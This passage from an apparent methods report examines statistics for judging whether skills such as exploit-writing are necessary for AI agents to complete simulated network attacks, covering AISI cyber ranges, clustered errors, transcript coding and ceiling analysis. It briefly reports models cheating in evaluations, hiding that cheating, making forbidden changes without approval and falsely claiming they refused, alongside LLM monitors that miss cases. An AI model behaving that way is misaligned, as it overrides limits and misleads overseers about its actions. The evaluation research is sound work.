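Suppose a benchmark has 36 successes on tasks about software flaws, all with a working exploit, and four on tasks about passwords, only one of them with an exploit. Plain consistency is 37/40, or about 0.93. If half of real break-ins use stolen passwords, weighted consistency is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63. Most of the drop comes from giving the four password successes as much weight as the other 36, so an evaluator should collect more password runs before relying on the result.

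Rodriguez and colleagues weight the attack techniques in their benchmark by how common each is in practice, although their overall result of 11 out of 50 counts every challenge equally. Weights for consistency should come from successful attacks, but the 12,000 records are of attempts to use AI, whether or not they succeeded. Weights also can't make up for a missing task, because a benchmark with no phishing tasks gives no consistency figure for phishing to multiply.

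Open-ended tasks can reveal routes that the designers did not plan. Evaluators give the agent a goal, such as reading a protected file, and build an environment with several weaknesses that resemble those of a real network. They score only whether the agent reaches the goal, and read the transcripts to see how it got there. An unintended shortcut counts as evidence about which capabilities are necessary, unless it exists only because of a mistake in the test. A leftover file containing the flag would be such a mistake, because no real company has one, but a shortcut through a forgotten administrator account would count, because real networks have such accounts.

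A realistic task isn't always open-ended. Google's 13 newer challenges simulate whole attacks, but they require several stages, such as exploiting one flaw, mapping the network and then exploiting another. If the designers have fixed those stages, evaluators can't use the challenges to learn whether an attacker could skip one. Gemini 3 Pro also solved none of them, so evaluators have no successes to check for cases where the model didn't use the capability. To test necessity, they need tasks that models sometimes complete and can approach in different ways.

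### Rating what each task demands

Evaluators can also describe tasks by the abilities they require, which makes it easier to see near-copies and gaps in a benchmark. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for this purpose. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above.

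They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a joint score for each question. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the joint scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order.

Zhou and colleagues then estimated the abilities of 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand, using only the questions on which no other demand was higher. A model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

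This number is much less sensitive to near-copies than an average score. Llama answered 62 percent of the natural science questions correctly. If someone repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, Llama's average score would fall below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level of demand would not change. Evaluators can also use the ratings to remove near-copies. Zhou and colleagues obtained consistent results from a much smaller set of questions, mostly by dropping those with redundant demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets.

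The ratings also showed that many benchmarks do not measure what their designers intended. Some lacked questions at certain levels of the ability they were supposed to test, and others required unrelated abilities. Most had no questions that required spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds. A similar check on a hacking benchmark could reveal that every task requires a high level of skill at writing exploits. The benchmark then could not show whether an attacker with little of that skill might succeed another way.

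The scales also helped predict which questions a model would get right. On familiar kinds of task, predictions based on the demand ratings separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives did, and their probabilities were more accurate. On new tasks and benchmarks, they were substantially better than the alternatives. This suggests that the ratings reflect real properties of the tasks, not just quirks of particular benchmarks.

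Zhou and colleagues explain individual failures in a way that resembles a claim of necessity. In their example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low, however strong its other abilities are. But each ability score is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, so the model will sometimes succeed on a task above its level. Such a success would not by itself show that the ability was unnecessary.

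Hacking tasks present a further difficulty, because the demand can depend on the route. Zhou and colleagues' scales so far cover only text, and most of their questions leave less room for alternatives than a network does. A rater who reads the description of a break-in task may picture the usual solution and give exploit-writing a 4. If the agent could also log in with a password from an old email, the task as a whole demands no exploit-writing at all. An evaluator should therefore rate each route separately and take the lowest result:

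Demand of the task for capability k = the smallest demand for k among all routes that complete the task

If a task has an exploit route rated 4 and a password route rated 0, its demand is 0. The evaluator can include only known routes, so a calculated demand may be too high if an unknown route is easier.

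## A simulated network attack completed by a few models

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that AISI built to see how far an agent can carry an attack by itself. Models sometimes complete the attack, but not always. The network has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

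According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), agents in the original study alternated between reasoning and acting, with standard hacking tools and a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists seven models in that study and two ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. None of the seven models completed either range.

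A model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

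In July, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards, published a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones, in one of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had completed a harder range with stronger security and no planted route.

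| Range | Model | Developer | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Last Ones** | Mythos Preview, first version | Anthropic | 3 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones** | Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 6 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones** | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 3 of 10 |
| **The Last Ones** | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 |
| **Cooling Tower** | Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 3 of 10 |
| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 11 of 11 |
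| **Zero Energy** | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 12 of 12 |

The counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The table is incomplete for The Last Ones. According to CAISI, four models whose weights are not public had finished it before Kimi K3, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

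### Steps the range requires and skills it may not

The steps of The Last Ones are largely sequential. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the agent explores the network, attacks a website, steals login details and moves from machine to machine. It then has to analyse compiled software, take over a system that controls other machines, tamper with the company's process for building software, and extract the data.

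A full completion includes all 32 steps, so each step is necessary by design, but the usual measures make some steps look more important than others. The two versions of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made 30 attempts, of which 12 were complete. Consistency is 1.00 for every step. Relevance would be 0/18, or 0, for a step that all 30 runs passed and 15/18, or 0.83, for a step that 15 runs passed. For the final step, it is 18/18, or 1.00. Relevance rises along the chain only because fewer runs reach the later steps, as in any sequential task.

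The design fixes what the agent must achieve at each step, but not always how. These are some possible alternatives, not routes that AISI has reported:

| What the agent must achieve | Skill that seems necessary | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| **Obtain login details** | Extracting passwords from a computer's memory | Finding a password in a file |
| **Move to another machine** | Exploiting a software flaw | Reusing a stolen password |
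| **Understand a compiled program** | Reading its machine code | Sending it inputs and observing the results |

An evaluator should therefore record how the agent completed each step as well as whether it did. The agent will have obtained login details in every completed attack, but it may not have extracted them from memory each time.

Failed runs are also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a record of steps can't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure isn't evidence that it lacked the skills to attack industrial equipment.

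The joint assessment also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits that run any code the attacker chooses. The leading American models succeeded on 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 still completed the simulated attack, The Last Ones, once, which would be a counterexample to the claim that completing a long network attack requires this skill. Results from the leading models alone might have made the skill look necessary. The evidence is limited because 41 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7 percent, and because The Last Ones is deliberately vulnerable and has no defenders.

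Zero Energy leaves more room for alternative routes. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the agents only a goal, to recover an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). AISI expected that they would need to begin by breaking into machines at the edge of the network, but a wrongly configured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without compromising those machines first.

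AISI plans to correct the error. But real companies misconfigure routers too, so evaluators could reasonably report the results both with and without the runs that used the shortcut.

### How much information twelve completions contain

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators read the transcripts of the 12 completions by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and found capability X in every one. If the completions were independent, the formula for a record without violations would give a 95 percent upper bound of 22 percent on the violation rate. But only three models produced the completions, with 3, 6 and 3 each. If a model always takes the same route, evaluators learn little from its completions after the first.

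A cluster is a group of runs that tend to have similar results. The within-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar those results are. It is 0 if two runs from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and 1 if all runs in a cluster have the same result. The example below assumes ρ is 0.5.

The first step is to count how many companions each completion has in its own cluster. Each completion in a cluster of three has two companions, and each one in the cluster of six has five. The average is:

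(3 × 2 + 6 × 5 + 3 × 2) / 12 = 3.5

Survey statisticians use this number to calculate the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

Design effect = 1 + 3.5 × 0.5 = 2.75

The formula usually appears as 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the cluster size. Here m is 4.5, not the simple average of 4, because half of the completions are in the largest cluster. The formula holds because the variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of runs. Those terms are zero for independent runs, but each pair within a cluster adds ρ times the variance of a single run.

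Dividing the number of completions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would carry as much information:

Effective sample size = 12 / 2.75 ≈ 4.4

Putting 4.4 into the formula for the upper bound in place of 12 gives:

v = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/4.4</sup> ≈ 0.50

So up to about half of all completions could lack X, even though all 12 observed completions had it. The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation:

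| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 7.1 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 2.05 | 5.9 | 40% |
| **0.5** | **2.75** | **4.4** | **50%** |
| 1 | 4.50 | 2.7 | 67% |

If evaluators instead count each model as one independent case, the three cases give a bound of 63 percent. The bound in the last row is slightly higher because the design effect gives the model with six completions twice the weight of the others.

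Using an effective sample size in this formula is a shortcut, since the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the chance of a clean record. A more explicit model makes a useful check. Suppose that each cluster has a 50 percent chance of repeating a single result throughout, and that otherwise its runs are independent. The correlation is again 0.5, and the bound is the value of v that solves:

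[0.5(1 − v) + 0.5(1 − v)<sup>3</sup>]<sup>2</sup> × [0.5(1 − v) + 0.5(1 − v)<sup>6</sup>] = 0.05

The solution is about 41 percent. This is lower than the shortcut's 50 percent but still nearly twice the figure for independent runs.

Treating the two versions of Mythos Preview as separate clusters is generous. They scored 3 and 6 out of 10, and if they were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18 percent of the time. Putting both versions in one cluster of nine raises the design effect to 4.25 and the bound to 65 percent. Two fully independent cases would give a bound of 78 percent.

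Khurdi (2026) measured correlations of this kind in *No Task Fails Every Time*, a study of agents that work in simulated business software and sometimes make harmful changes that they cannot undo. The correlation between runs of the same combination of model and task was 0.21 across 100 combinations, and 0.31 among the seven that produced any damage. Khurdi also cites a figure of 0.48 from an earlier benchmark, ClawsBench, but warns that it isn't directly comparable because it is based on graded scores. The 0.5 is near the highest of these figures, but it remains an assumption because none of them concerns the capabilities that agents used in a network attack.

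### Why runs resemble one another

Runs by the same model share the same weights and differ mainly because models generate text partly at random, which can change the outcome. In one of Khurdi's tasks, agents had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Models from all six families in the study went ahead without approval in some runs, but none did so in every run. Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 5 of 32. Counting all of a model's runs as a single case would discard this information, at least for behaviour like this.

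Different models can also resemble each other, because developers train them on much of the same text and reuse methods from one model to the next. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Counting only errors matters because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

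The models' errors were substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate models. This is a problem for tests of necessity because only the most capable models complete hard tasks, so the successes may come from the least independent models. But the study used exam questions, and models that make the same mistakes on an exam may still attack a network in different ways.

Results from AISI's tests of hacking skill hint that models from the same developer behave similarly. AISI looked for attempts to cheat, such as searching the internet for a solution. The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, reports cheating attempts at rates of 11.4 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models and 7.8 and 9.1 percent for two Anthropic models. This is weak evidence, since the two Anthropic models would have the two lowest rates one time in ten even if the developer made no difference. Models from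 one developer can also differ sharply. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its two successors always succeeded.

A model from a different company isn't necessarily independent either. Developers sometimes train a new model on the output of an existing one, a practice called distillation. The Decoder has suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the American models at writing exploits. If Kimi K3 was trained on the output of one of those models, it may have picked up some of that model's habits, which would make its completion of The Last Ones less independent than it appears.

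Shared tools also make agents' routes more similar. If evaluators give every agent the same password-cracking program, many agents will probably try passwords first, even if they would have started differently with other tools. Token limits can have a similar effect because they cut off slow routes for every model.

All 12 completions also took place on one network, and separating them by model does not change that. For a claim about company networks in general, they count as a single case, which gives an upper bound of 95 percent. The 23 completions of Zero Energy would give a bound of 12 percent if they were independent, but they come from two closely related models on one network, and all of them started with the same faulty router. Even if X had been present in every completion on all three ranges, evaluators would have evidence from only three networks, all built by AISI.

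Finally, runs are not independent if agents can exchange messages or files, since many successes may then come from a single discovery. Evaluators can reduce this risk by giving each run its own environment. Khurdi created a new database for every run and checked that repeating the same actions in separate copies gave the same result apart from timestamps.

### Correcting for clusters

When the data contain some violations, evaluators can estimate the effect of clustering instead of assuming it. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) introduced clustered standard errors to language-model evaluation. A standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if someone repeated the study. The clustered version adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them:

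Standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ<sub>c</sub> (Σ<sub>i in c</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x̄))<sup>2</sup>]

Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if completion i had the capability and 0 if it did not, x̄ is the average (the consistency), and c is a cluster. The deviations within a cluster add up to a large total if they all have the same sign, but cancel out if their signs differ.

Suppose that all nine completions by Mythos Preview had capability X and all three by GPT-5.5 lacked it. Consistency is then 9/12, or 0.75, with an ordinary standard error of 0.125. If each of the two versions of Mythos Preview is a separate cluster and GPT-5.5 is a third, the deviations from 0.75 add up to 0.75, 1.50 and −2.25 in the three clusters. The clustered standard error is 0.23, almost twice as large as the ordinary one.

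The difference can be greater in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, cites a finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the ordinary ones. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a threefold difference means the effective sample size is a ninth of the number of runs.

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, is another way to estimate uncertainty. A computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. For clustered data, it should draw whole clusters first. To test necessity, it could draw model families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task. AISI used 1,000 such resamples of tasks and runs to estimate how long a hacking task each model can complete. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) resampled the 150 rules used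 to build its 600 office tasks, because tasks based on the same rule are near-copies.

Neither method works well with two or three clusters. In the example where GPT-5.5 supplies every violation, 30 percent of resamples of three models omit GPT-5.5 and give a consistency of 1.00. About 4 percent contain only GPT-5.5 and give a consistency of 0. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0 to 1, which covers every possible value.

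Both methods fail when there are no violations. Every deviation from the average is then zero, so the clustered standard error is zero, and every resample also has no violations. An evaluator who reported these results without comment would seem to have proved the capability necessary. Evaluators instead have to take a correlation from elsewhere, as in the example with 12 completions, and show how the bound changes with it.

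Hierarchical Bayesian models make such assumptions explicit. Each model has its own violation rate, which varies around a rate for its family, and the family rates vary around an overall rate. The estimate for a model with few completions then draws partly on data from related models. AISI has published HiBayES, a framework for modelling evaluation data in layers like these.

The analysis begins with a prior, a statement of which violation rates are plausible before seeing the data. The prior prevents false certainty when the data contain no violations, but it has a large influence when there are few families. For three independent cases without a violation, the ordinary upper bound on the violation rate is 63 percent. A prior that treats every rate as equally likely lowers that bound to 53 percent without any new data.

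A simpler check is to leave out one model family at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. AISI did something similar with individual models when it estimated how quickly the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling. It estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it left out. In the example with three violations, leaving out OpenAI raises consistency from 0.75 to 1.00, while leaving out Anthropic lowers it to 0. Any conclusion from those data would therefore depend on which developers' models the evaluators had tested.

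Leaving out a model family can't reveal a violation if the full record contains none. Leaving one out is more useful when evaluators chose capability X by searching through the data, because they can choose X using one developer's models and then test that choice on another's. Khurdi followed this principle by fixing the criteria for each claim before running the held-out models. One of those criteria led him to downgrade a finding he had initially favoured.

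### Coding transcripts without knowing the outcome

All of these calculations depend on correct records of whether each run used the capability. To keep the outcome from influencing the coders, evaluators can define the capability in writing, hide the model's name and the final result, and have two people code each transcript separately.

Blinding coders is difficult on a sequential range, because a transcript that reaches step 30 obviously belongs to a run that did well. One solution is to show coders only one section of a transcript, such as the agent's attempt to obtain login details. The section should end before coders can see how much further the agent got. Coders should also receive sections from failed runs, mixed in with the others.

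Evaluators can then check how well the coders agree. Suppose that two coders read 30 sections. Both find the capability in 20, neither finds it in 6, and they disagree about 4, with each coder finding it in two that the other does not. They agree 87 percent of the time. But each found the capability in 22 of the 30 sections, so they would have agreed about 61 percent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

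κ = (0.867 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders should settle their disagreements before anyone reveals the outcomes.

Annotator agreement can be very high when the question is clear. In *SEAM*, Zhou and colleagues asked two blind annotators whether they would carry out office tasks as instructed. The annotators declined in all 144 judgements of harmful versions and agreed in 71 of 72 judgements of harmless versions. Deciding whether an agent "used reverse engineering" is likely to be harder, since it may try several methods before one works.

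Runs of up to 100 million tokens are too long for people to read in full, so AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model as a monitor to read each transcript and mark whole runs and individual actions as cheating or not. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had already identified. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums.

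If a monitor misses the capability in a successful run, that run looks like a violation of necessity. A monitor that misses it in 10 percent of the runs that used it has a 72 percent chance of reporting at least one false violation among 12 successes that all used it. People should therefore read every apparent violation. They should also read a sample of the successes where the monitor found the capability, because false alarms there would hide real violations. It is safer to use a monitor from a different model family than the agent, since one from the same family could miss the same things the agent does.

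Coders should rely on what the agent did rather than what it said it did. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In Khurdi's study, models from one family made the forbidden change while saying they had refused. A grader relying on those statements would have recorded a safe refusal, but comparing the database before and after each run showed the damage.

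## Benchmark scores across many models

Coding transcripts is slow, and developers publish few of them, but they publish a table of benchmark scores for almost every model. An evaluator could use these tables to ask whether a minimum score on one test is necessary for a given score on a proxy for a hazardous task. Each model would be one case with two scores. For example, the first could be its score on a test of exploit-writing, and the second could be the share of a simulated network attack that it completes.

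In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2016) developed a method for numbers like these. The researcher plots each case on a graph, with the supposed condition (X) on the horizontal axis and the outcome (Y) on the vertical axis. If a low X rules out a high Y, the upper-left corner will be empty.

One of Dul's examples covers 108 sales representatives who took a personality test and whose supervisors rated their sales ability. Almost none of the representatives with low ambition scores had high ratings, and Dul concludes that an ambition score of at least 30 is necessary for a rating of 4. About 80 percent of the representatives had that much ambition, but only about 10 percent earned that rating. An ordinary regression would suggest that ambition hardly matters, because it explained only 7 percent of the variation in ratings.

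### Ceiling lines and effect size

Five constructed models show how the method works:

| Model | Benchmark score (X) | Hazardous-task score (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 10 |
| C | 55 | 30 |
| D | 70 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 80 |

A ceiling line separates the empty corner from the rest of the graph. Dul's default is a staircase whose height at any benchmark score is the highest hazardous-task score among models with that benchmark score or less. It starts at the model with the lowest benchmark score and steps up at each model with a higher hazardous-task score than every model to its left.

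The effect size, d, is the empty area above the ceiling (C) as a share of the total area in which cases could fall (S):

d = C / S

The total area is usually the rectangle between the lowest and highest observed scores, which here is (90 − 20) × (80 − 0), or 5,600 units. The empty area has four parts:

| Benchmark scores | Width | Height above the ceiling | Empty area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
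| 40 to 55 | 15 | 70 | 1,050 |
| 55 to 70 | 15 | 50 | 750 |
| 70 to 90 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| **Total** | 70 | | **3,800** |

So d is 3,800/5,600, or 0.68. Dul suggests calling an effect small if d is below 0.1, medium from 0.1, large from 0.3 and very large from 0.5. He also suggests rejecting a claim of necessity if d is below 0.1. He found that about half of more than 150 effects from different studies were small and about 10 percent were large.

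Dul also offers a straight ceiling, a regression line through the upper-left corners of the staircase. It is less sensitive to single cases, but usually leaves some cases above it. In data on individualism and innovation in 28 countries, d is 0.42 with the staircase and 0.31 with the straight line, which leaves two countries above it. Dul recommends the staircase for small datasets. The staircase is also better for a safety claim, because any model above the straight line may be a violation that the straight line would ignore.

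Both ceilings adapt to the data, whereas the consistency measure for graded scores compares every case with a fixed diagonal, where the condition and outcome scores are equal. Dul notes that his method therefore usually finds considerably more necessary conditions in the same data.

### The bottleneck table

A bottleneck table converts the ceiling into minimum requirements:

| Desired hazardous-task score | Lowest benchmark score that allows it |
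|---|---|
| 10 | 40 |
| 30 | 55 |
| 40 | 70 |
| 60 | 70 |
| 80 | 90 |

The table shows only the lowest benchmark score at which any tested model has reached a given score on the hazardous task, so a developer cannot use it to show that a model scoring below 70 on the benchmark is unable to reach 40 on the task. With a staircase, new models can lower a requirement but never raise it. The requirement of 70 comes partly from a gap in the data, since no model scored between 55 and 70 on the benchmark. If a new model scored 60 on the benchmark and 40 on the task, the requirement would fall to 60.

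### The permutation test

An empty corner can also occur by chance. To check for this, the researcher shuffles only the hazardous-task scores among the models and recalculates d. The p-value is the share of all possible orders in which d is at least as large as in the real data.

Five scores have 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Only the original order, in which both scores rise together, gives a d of 0.68. Any other order puts a higher hazardous-task score to the left of a lower one, which raises the ceiling somewhere and shrinks the empty area. The exact p-value is therefore 1/120, or 0.008. For larger datasets, software uses a random sample of the orders. The *Glossary* of Dul's online book on the method calls this an approximate permutation test.

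### Why any two rising scores pass

The very large effect and the p-value well below the customary 0.05 for the five models are weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation takes no account of what the benchmark measures. Suppose the same five models scored 30, 45, 60, 75 and 85 on a test of French poetry. The empty area would be 3,200 of 4,400 units, so knowledge of French poetry would have a d of 0.73 as a necessary condition for the hazardous task. That is higher than the figure for exploit-writing, and the p-value would again be 1/120.

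If the axes are swapped, the hazardous-task score also appears to be necessary for the benchmark score, with a d of 0.56 and the same p-value. Even four models are enough for a significant result if their scores rise together, because four scores can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 1/24, or 0.042.

Scores don't have to be perfectly correlated to cause this problem. For the blog post *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, Feraco (2026) simulated pairs of variables with an ordinary correlation of about 0.40. The average effect size d was 0.20 with 250 cases and 0.17 with 10,000, both medium effects on Dul's scale. The effect shrank because larger samples are more likely to include a few cases in the corner that smaller samples leave empty.

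The same problem may affect published findings. *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis*, a preprint, proposes estimating the range of effect sizes that the correlation alone could produce, which it calls the "range of spuriousness". Of 25 published effects it examined, 20 fell within that range.

Dul's own example comes from the Oldenburg region of Germany, where, over a decade, years with few nesting storks never had many human births (d = 0.73). He explains that as more people settled in the region, they put up more tall buildings, where storks like to nest, and had more babies. General ability could be a similar third factor for language models, raising their scores on both exploit-writing and the hazardous task.

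A ranking of models can easily suggest a ranking of necessary skills, as a study of office agents shows. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 customer-support tasks in a simulated online shop built by their company, Surge AI. Weak models mostly failed at tool use and planning, while strong ones failed at common-sense reasoning. The researchers arranged five capabilities in a hierarchy that models "must master", but stronger models may simply be better at all five. The researchers also saw one capability partly make up for another when Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched with an email address it had invented, got no result and then found the customer another way. They acknowledge that the levels overlap and recommend the hierarchy mainly as a diagnostic aid.

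### The general factor in model scores

AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people's scores on mental tests, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Many scores were missing, so the analysis estimated each of them from the five most similar cases. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All its main weights were positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for a set of very hard mathematics problems to 0.30 for a test of graduate-level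 science.

Epoch AI compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape. Only one might be larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at acting through software and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the analyst named it "Claudiness".

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the same models. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One passage on the page reverses the last two figures, but the main summary gives them in this order.)

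Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). A table of models from a single year would probably show more disagreement.

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The blog attributes such conflicts to studies that did not meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, including a wide enough variety of tests. A general factor therefore describes a particular set of models and tests, and may not correspond to a single ability inside the models.

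Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark tables look about the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

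The difference matters for claims of necessity because, if the contingent explanation is right, a developer could build a strong model without the supposedly necessary skill, and that model might complete the hazardous task some other way. A table of models that all have the skill cannot rule this out.

### Strong models that lack one skill

As with single runs, a model without the skill is evidence about necessity only if it had a realistic chance of succeeding some other way. The informative models are therefore those that are strong in general but lack the one skill. Such a model should fail if the skill is necessary and succeed if general ability is enough.

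Suppose that a sixth model, F, has the general ability of model E but scores only 30 on exploit-writing:

| Hazardous-task score of model F | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1/720, or 0.001 |
| 70 | 0.25 | 132/720, or 0.18 |

If F scores 70, it is a clear counterexample. The permutation test result is no longer significant, as it should be, but d is still medium on Dul's scale. If F scores 5, it provides better evidence for necessity than the other five models together, yet d falls from 0.68 to 0.67. Effect size measures empty space but doesn't account for which models had a realistic chance of filling it.

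Adding an uninformative model can make the result look stronger. If evaluators add a sixth model, an obsolete one that scored 5 on the benchmark and 0 on the hazardous task, d rises to 0.74 and the p-value falls to 1/360.

Models like F are rare when benchmarks agree closely. If scores on two tests follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.73, only about 4 percent of the models in the top tenth on one test will score below the median on the other, so a table of 250 models would contain about one such model on average. If the two tests were unrelated, half of the top tenth on one would score below the median on the other.

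Some models have uneven capabilities. Kimi K3 turned none of 41 Chrome flaws into working exploits but completed a simulated network attack once. Specialised models may provide other examples, although a general ranking can hide them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on it despite being very capable in their own field.

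Evaluators also have to check that an uneven profile of scores reflects capability. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models on hazardous chemical and biological knowledge, on resistance to repeated attempts to extract harmful content, and on how usable the content was when a model did comply. These scores correlated only weakly to moderately, from 0.33 to 0.56, but with 12 models a rough 95 percent interval around the highest correlation runs from about 0 to 0.86. A model that has the capability can also score low because it refuses to answer.

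### An unrelated benchmark as a control

Evaluators can repeat the analysis with a benchmark that should be unrelated to the hazardous task, such as one for French poetry. If skill at French poetry appears as necessary as skill at exploit-writing, the exploit-writing result is not evidence that the task requires exploit-writing in particular.

One control could be unusual by chance, so it is better to use several. Suppose evaluators choose 19 unrelated benchmarks in advance, and exploit-writing has a larger d than all of them. If exploit-writing were no different from the controls, it would come first out of 20 only 5 percent of the time. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the controls match exploit-writing in difficulty and spread of scores. An easy test on which most models score above 90 would produce a different ceiling whether or not it was relevant.

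It is also hard to be sure that a control is unrelated. Vision tests may be a poor control for a claim about hacking, because an agent that operates a computer through its screen may need vision. They look suitable only because Epoch AI found that some models were relatively good at agentic tasks and poor at vision. Epoch AI would like to see whether a benchmark of an unusual task also follows the general factor, but notes that outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

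Beating the controls shows that exploit-writing is more closely connected to the hazardous task than general ability explains. The connection could still come from something narrower, such as training on computer-security texts, which might improve both exploit-writing and the ability to find passwords.

### Comparing models of similar ability

Another check is to compare models only with others of about the same general ability. These six constructed models belong to two generations:

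| Generation | Benchmark score (X) | Hazardous-task score (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| **Older** | 20 | 10 |
| **Older** | 30 | 0 |
| **Older** | 40 | 5 |
| **Newer** | 70 | 70 |
| **Newer** | 80 | 80 |
| **Newer** | 90 | 60 |

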